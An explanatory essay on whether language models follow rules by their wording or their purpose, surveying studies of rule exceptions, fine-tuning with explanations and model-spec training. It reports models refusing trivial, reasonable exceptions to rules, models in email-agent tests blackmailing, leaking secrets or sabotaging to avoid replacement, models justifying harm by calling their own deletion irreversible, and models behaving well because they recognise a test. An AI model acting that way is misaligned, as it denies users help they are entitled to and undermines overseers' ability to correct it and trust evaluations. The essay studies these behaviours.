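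The 13 models in this study refused almost every request. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, three Llama models, three Gemini 2.5 models, and Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Ten scenarios at six levels each gave 60 comparisons with people. The OpenAI models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, and the Gemini models, which were the most flexible, did so in 48. When a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn, 72.7% of people accepted the return, reasoning that the damage wasn't the customer's fault. o1 refused because the policy required the shirt to be in its original condition.

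Asking for moral reasoning didn't help much. When the researchers told GPT-4o to weigh the consequences, it answered that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. When they told it to think about virtue, it called the purchase a minor breach of integrity. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

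#### Fine-tuning on answers and on explanations

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained models on what people had answered, either as a bare yes or no or with the person's explanation added. These are the average distances from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Yes or no, with explanation | 15.9 | 21.9 |
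| With explanation, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 explanations per scenario helped far more than training it on 303 bare answers per scenario. OpenAI's system had rejected many of the training sets, so the two results come from slightly different sets of scenarios. In the training examples, the yes or no came before the explanation, so the trained model answered before giving any reasons. The improvement therefore can't have come from writing out its reasoning before answering.

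Fine-tuning Gemini on bare answers worked slightly better than fine-tuning it on explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues' claim that explanations are critical for making models decide as people do therefore holds for only one of the two models they fine-tuned. Explanations may matter most when there are few examples, since each explanation carries more information than a one-word answer.

The improvement carried over to new scenarios. For instance, a model trained only on the flour scenario also answered more like people in the ones about shirts and loans. To check whether the trained models were lenient in the right places or had just learned to say yes more often, the researchers put the six levels in every possible order. No other order matched people's answers as well as the real one, so the models had evidently learned something about which exceptions are small.

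### Breaking a rule and departing from it

Models responded to the spirit of a rule in Nunes and colleagues' study but stuck to the letter over a single cent in DiSorbo and colleagues' study. The results differ partly because Nunes and colleagues asked whether somebody had broken a rule, while DiSorbo and colleagues asked whether to make an exception. You can think that paying $10.01 breaks your friend's limit and pay it anyway, because your friend won't mind. You can also think that a policy is pointless in a particular case and still apply it, because changing it isn't your job.

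The blame experiment by Struchiner and colleagues suggests that people keep these questions apart only when prompted. Those who could assess blame separately were more likely to say that a harmless act had broken the rule. GPT-4o seems to have registered what people noticed about the flour, since its refusals mentioned that the difference was only one cent, but it didn't treat this as a reason to go over the limit. Its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but they give no sign that it missed how trivial the cent was.

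The scenarios also differed in whether they stated the rule's purpose. The restaurant story gives the owner's reason for banning dogs. The friend's $10 limit and the pizza shop's 10-mile limit are not explained, so the model has to infer their purpose before using it. A model could be good at using a stated purpose but poor at inferring one.

Even on the question about violations, some of the models favoured the text. In the experiment with the waiting instruction, Claude 3 Opus classed 98% of cases where somebody had broken the text of the rule but not its purpose as violations. Participants in the study by Struchiner and colleagues did so in 62% of such cases, though with partly different rules. So the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A model can give some weight to purpose but so much to the text that the purpose rarely changes what it does.

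Neither study put both questions to the same model about the same case, which would be the most direct way to settle this. *Blind Refusal* (2026) does something similar with another kind of request. It reports that language models refuse to help users get around unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules, and it scores separately whether a response would let the user evade the rule and whether the model considers if the rule deserves to be obeyed. The second measure distinguishes refusals that involve a judgement one could argue with from those that just apply the rule's text.

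All 13 models that refused exceptions came out in 2025 or earlier, so later models may not refuse them as consistently. Newer models still have trouble with exceptions, though. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models, including recent ones such as GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3, can apply a policy written into the prompt. The models often failed to revise a verdict when an exception applied. They also applied exceptions that didn't fit, typically because one phrase in the conversation resembled the exception's wording and they overlooked the rest. The look-matcher would make this second mistake if it had learned what exceptions look like.

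### Whether purpose is one more pattern

A sceptic can say that responding to purpose is just more pattern matching. A model has read about many restaurants and may have learned that noisy animals don't belong in them. It would then object to the squawking parrot without considering this owner's reason for banning dogs. The restaurant experiments can't rule this out, because the owner's purpose was the one anybody would expect.

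A tester could find out by keeping the rule and the animals the same and changing only the purpose:

| Why the owner banned dogs | Quiet guide dog on the floor | Barking dog in a carrier bag | Squawking parrot in a cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent noise | admit | refuse | refuse |
| To protect customers who are allergic to dogs | refuse | refuse | admit |
| To keep claws off a soft new floor | refuse | admit | admit |

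These are the verdicts of someone who goes entirely by the rule's purpose. A literalist would refuse both dogs and admit the parrot every time. That is correct for allergies, so testing only that purpose wouldn't distinguish a literalist from someone who follows the purpose. A model that had only learned that noisy animals are unwelcome would give the verdicts in the top row whatever the owner's reason was. A system has to use the owner's reason to get all three rows right, and the soft floor is an unusual enough reason that the system probably couldn't rely on memory.

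A system that tracks a rule's purpose functions differently from one that matches cases by how they look, even if "whatever defeats the stated purpose" is itself a pattern, as a sceptic may answer.

#### Which purpose?

It's harder to say which purpose a system should be sensitive to. The owner bans dogs so that customers aren't disturbed, wants them undisturbed so that they come back, and wants them back to earn a living. If a film star arrives with a yapping terrier and the publicity would fill the restaurant for a month, admitting the dog would defeat the rule's immediate purpose but help the owner earn a living.

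Schauer points out that each justification usually rests on a deeper one, and that someone can consult the purpose behind a rule without having to consult all the others. Someone who keeps going deeper will end up weighing everything that matters in each case, and the rule will then have no force of its own. Moral particularists similarly think that no principle settles a moral question in advance. As Schauer reads the old debate, Hart would at most have let a judge consider the purpose of the particular rule, while Fuller was more willing to consider the purpose of law as a whole.

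The experiments with dogs avoid this problem by stating one purpose and asking about it, but the flour example leaves the purpose open. If the limit was meant to save money, going over it by a cent hardly matters, but going over by five dollars does. If having a birthday cake matters most, you might pay $15. People refused more often as the price rose, which suggests that they had something like saving money in mind, but a shopper who bought the flour at any price wouldn't have been ignoring the friend's purposes.

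### When the strict answer is right

Sometimes a person who understands a rule will still refuse to make an exception. In another scenario, a family can get food stamps the same day if its monthly income is $150 or less, and otherwise may wait up to 45 days. Most participants (79.1%) gave same-day stamps to a family with $151. That is kind, but the same reasoning would then cover a family with $152, and a counsellor who stretches the limit may be unfair to families turned away by a stricter one. The limit may exist so that counsellors don't have to decide who deserves help.

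DiSorbo and colleagues accept that following a rule rigidly can be better when exceptions have legal consequences or affect many other people. They argue that their scenarios are different because the people dealing with the model bear the consequences. That's true of the scenario about a friend who wants flour, but not obviously of the ones about food stamps or a driver who considers running a red light to help someone.

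Their standard was also the judgement of ordinary people, and professionals may judge differently. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran had GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the earlier decision agreed with precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. Law students showed the same pattern, and professional judges showed the opposite. If the judges are the standard, GPT-4o was too formal, though a defendant who has to face many different judges might prefer the students' adherence to precedent.

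A model can also be stricter about some rules than others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how five models read 56 rules. Most of the models leaned towards broad readings overall, but they tended to read a rule about being ethical and avoiding harm narrowly, and always read one about minimizing existential risks broadly. A single score for how literal a model is would hide these differences between rules.

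A refusal or an exception alone doesn't show whether a system understands a rule's purpose. A tester can learn more by changing the reason for the rule. Suppose a friend sends you to buy flour and says, "Don't pay more than $10, I'm trying to be good about money." Another friend says, "Don't pay more than $10, that's all there is on the card." The flour costs $10.01 both times. Buying it makes sense for the first friend, but the second friend's payment will fail. A shopper who refuses both times is reading only the number, and one who tries to buy it both times has learned to allow small overages without learning what the limit is for.

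## Whether learning the reason for a norm changes how it is extended

The two friends gave the shopper their reasons along with the limit. A teacher can also give the reason first and have the learner judge new cases later, without a reminder. If the learner works from the reason, a different reason should lead to different verdicts on those cases, even when the examples are the same.

Suppose two trainees spend the same year observing at the library door. The librarian tells one that food stains the books and attracts pests. The other hears that the café in the lobby pays the library a high rent in return for a ban on outside food. All the food visitors carried that year came from outside, so both reasons fit every case.

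| New item | Trainee who heard about the books | Trainee who heard about the café |
|---|---|---|
| Slice of cake from the café | refuse | admit |
| Open pot of sugary paint | refuse | admit |
| Sealed tin of biscuits from home | admit | refuse |

A look-matcher would give the same three verdicts whichever reason it had heard. So would a pattern matcher in Chang and colleagues' sense, because both trainees saw the same examples and so have the same coverage. If the trainees' verdicts differ as they do in the table, the difference must come from what the librarian told them. An experimenter should also include someone who heard the reason but never stood at the door, to test whether the examples contributed anything.

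### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on language models. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues added a stage of training on documents that discuss the spec and explain the reasons behind it.

The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, before it had any training in conversation. They trained one copy on documents saying that the assistant likes certain cheeses because they are affordable and easy to get. They trained the other on documents saying that it likes the same cheeses out of loyalty to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

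The copies extended these preferences differently. The copy with the affordability documents favoured cheaper things in areas like art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the America documents more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents alone might explain how the models extended the values. The dataset published with *Model Spec Midtraining* contains 6,400 pro-America documents about cheese, but 1,400 of them come under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy", and training on those could be enough to make a model more nationalistic. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models on the documents and on general conversations, but not on the cheese conversations. These models extended the values less well than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. So the cheese examples did contribute, although they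 fit both values equally well and couldn't have determined which one a model adopted.

### Resisting temptation, with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also ran a harder test in which, unlike in the cream cheese test, the models had something at stake. Each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. The models' spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, quite unlike an email agent's work.

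Training on the documents and then the examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with the reasoning written out, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with many more examples, both methods brought the rate close to zero on Qwen3-32B. For that model, learning the reasons first seems to have greatly reduced the number of examples needed, without achieving anything that examples with reasoning couldn't.

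*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the technical account of Anthropic's work on blackmail. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three invented scenarios that gave it the chance. Before this training, it did so 22% of the time.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
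|---|---|---|
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining them with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first two kinds of training showed the same good behaviour in the same kinds of scenario. To get the reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They removed those instructions before training.

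In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model isn't tempted. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The existing limit dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit and says it would first want to know why that incident happened, because the answer determines what would have to change before a higher limit was safe. This looks much less like blackmail than the other examples do, yet training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better on a broader assessment than models trained on either of the larger sets that included reasoning.

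### Reasons or just better examples?

The amount of text can't explain why the extra reasoning helped, since the first two sets in the table were about the same size and the advice set was a tenth as large. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each set and got similar results.

The quality of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. As the last step in preparing the advice conversations, Claude reread each one alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, so advice about dilemmas isn't enough by itself, and the content of the answers matters a great deal. But the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. The other experiment has the same problem. Its most effective instructions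 told the model to be "deeply opposed to deception" and to leave final decisions to humans, so the examples may have taught firmer norms along with better reasons.

The content of training documents matters in other experiments too. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found that small models became harder to misuse after training on text based on Claude's constitution, but not after training on text produced by a nearly identical process from a handbook about careful work.

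Li and colleagues separated the effect of reasons from that of other useful content more directly. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many smaller rules to match the second in length. They trained models on equal amounts of text for each spec. The explanations and the smaller rules both reduced harmful behaviour, so a longer list of rules can have some of the same effect as an explanation.

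Explanations had a clearer advantage in stopping models from twisting the rules. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes models that justified causing harm by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. In Qwen2.5-32B, this misuse fell from 20% with rules alone to 12% with extra, smaller rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. We would expect this if the models learned from the explanations what the rules were for. It is also better evidence than the overall rates, because we would have no particular reason to expect a model that had only learned to behave more cautiously to improve more with explanations than with extra rules.

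The models may instead have learned a habit of stopping to think. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, Claude considers five options before it accepts its replacement, whereas an untrained model typically called blackmail a grey area and went ahead. A tester could check this by making the model choose an action before it writes anything else, as DiSorbo and colleagues did with their verdicts. If the benefit disappeared, the training would mainly have taught the model to deliberate, though it would still need good reasons to draw on when it did.

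Training on documents about good conduct has not always worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. The documents included the AIs' reasons for their choices. The two copies differed as expected on questions close to these stories, but the difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, both copies did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set, which suggests that exposure to the topic mattered more than what the documents said about it.

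This result counts against any general claim that reading reasons changes conduct. But OpenAI followed the documents with training in mathematics, coding and similar tasks, and included no examples of the conduct in question. The result is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone.

### Owls and acacia trees

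A reason might also work without the model using it *as* a reason, by linking the examples to something the model learned earlier. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a link can be enough to make training on one preference produce another. The researchers trained models on documents about an invented character, Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees. Liking owls is no reason to like acacias. After this training, the models still expressed neither preference. The researchers then fine-tuned them to say that their favourite animal was the owl, and the models began to name the acacia as their favourite tree. Models that had the owl training without the documents never did.

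The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models to prefer cats, it never chose the acacia, and when they fine-tuned it to prefer eagles, it chose the acacia 9% of the time. Habits can also be linked indirectly. If one set of documents links habits A and B, and another links B and C, training the model on A can produce C, even though no document mentions A and C together.

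In both the owl and cheese experiments, earlier documents determine how a model extends later examples, but only the cheese documents give a reason. So a model can pass a test that changes the reasons just by learning which things go together.

According to The Decoder, Li and colleagues found that the cheese documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough. The owl documents fall somewhere in between. The instructions for writing them called the two preferences a "marker" of the character and added that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, which states a definite connection without explaining it. Models may need a text to state some connection clearly, and an explanation may be only one way to do so.

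A better way to tell a reason from an association is to change a fact the reason depends on. If both cheese models were told that Brie now costs less than cream cheese, the model that favors cream cheese for its affordability should switch to Brie, against the examples it trained on, while the pro-America model should stay with cream cheese. A learned association between cream cheese and affordability gives no reason to switch. If the models responded this way to many such changes, association would be a poor explanation of their behavior.

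The tester would have to choose changes that the documents hadn't already covered. Brie from Wisconsin would be a poor test for the pro-America model, because 1,600 of its documents are about what makes a cheese American, and some discuss where producers make it, so the model could have read the answer.

### Did the models recognize the test?

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose general training ended before anyone published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have memorized it. They could still have recognized it as a test, because an engineer's affair came to light suspiciously close to the moment that engineer was about to shut them down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model's output so often stated that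 it was being tested.

Researchers can check inside a model whether learning reasons has taught it to spot tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites a case where a model almost never misbehaved in tests, but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing them. The same method could compare a model trained with reasons and one trained only on examples. If the model trained with reasons lost its advantage under suppression, the reasons had probably taught it to spot tests, but test recognition wouldn't explain an advantage that remained.

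This explanation doesn't work as well for the cheese. A model that recognized the test would still need to know whether to favour cheap things or American ones, and it couldn't learn that from the cheese conversations. It could, however, have worked out from the documents what its trainers wanted and played along. A commenter raised this worry in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, and one of the researchers replied that the model was trained on the documents before it learned to be an assistant with a name. The researcher conceded that a more capable model might later realize that the documents were artificial. The worry applies more strongly to the email experiments, where the models had already been trained as assistants.

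### Teaching a person the reason

We could raise all these doubts about the trainee who heard about the books. The explanation gave the trainee more information than the cases did, and it worked partly by reminding the trainee of earlier experiences, such as juice on a page or ants in a kitchen. The trainee may also behave well only because the librarian is watching.

Some of these doubts are weaker than they look, for both people and models. If a reason is "richer data" because it identifies which features matter, learning from that data is a large part of learning the reason. And no one could understand that food harms books without connecting it to something they already knew. These explanations are alternatives to grasping the principle only if the extra material would have worked just as well without the reason, or if the connection is as arbitrary as the one between owls and acacias.

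People also extend examples differently when they look for reasons, and sometimes they do worse. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people learn to sort ten vehicles into two made-up categories. One category was for vehicles suited to cold climates and the other for vehicles suited to warm ones, but some participants saw two exceptions to this pattern. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so participants could sort all ten correctly by memorizing the colours. Some had to explain why each vehicle belonged in its category, while others just said what they were thinking. When there were exceptions, 52% of those who explained never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of the others. Those who explained had learned more about the climates and less about the individual colours.

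These people made up their own explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a teacher supplies one. It does suggest that explaining leads people to look for a broad pattern, which misleads them if the cases don't quite fit it. A trainee who knows about the stains might likewise forget that the librarian always lets one elderly donor bring in tea, which the list-keeper would remember.

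A person can also know the reason for a rule without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in models trained on documents about the constitution. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. An employer likewise may not know whether a new attendant turns away outside food because of the café's lease or because the librarian is standing there. The employer can check whether the attendant still turns food away when the librarian is at lunch, and then whether the attendant stops after hearing that the café has closed.
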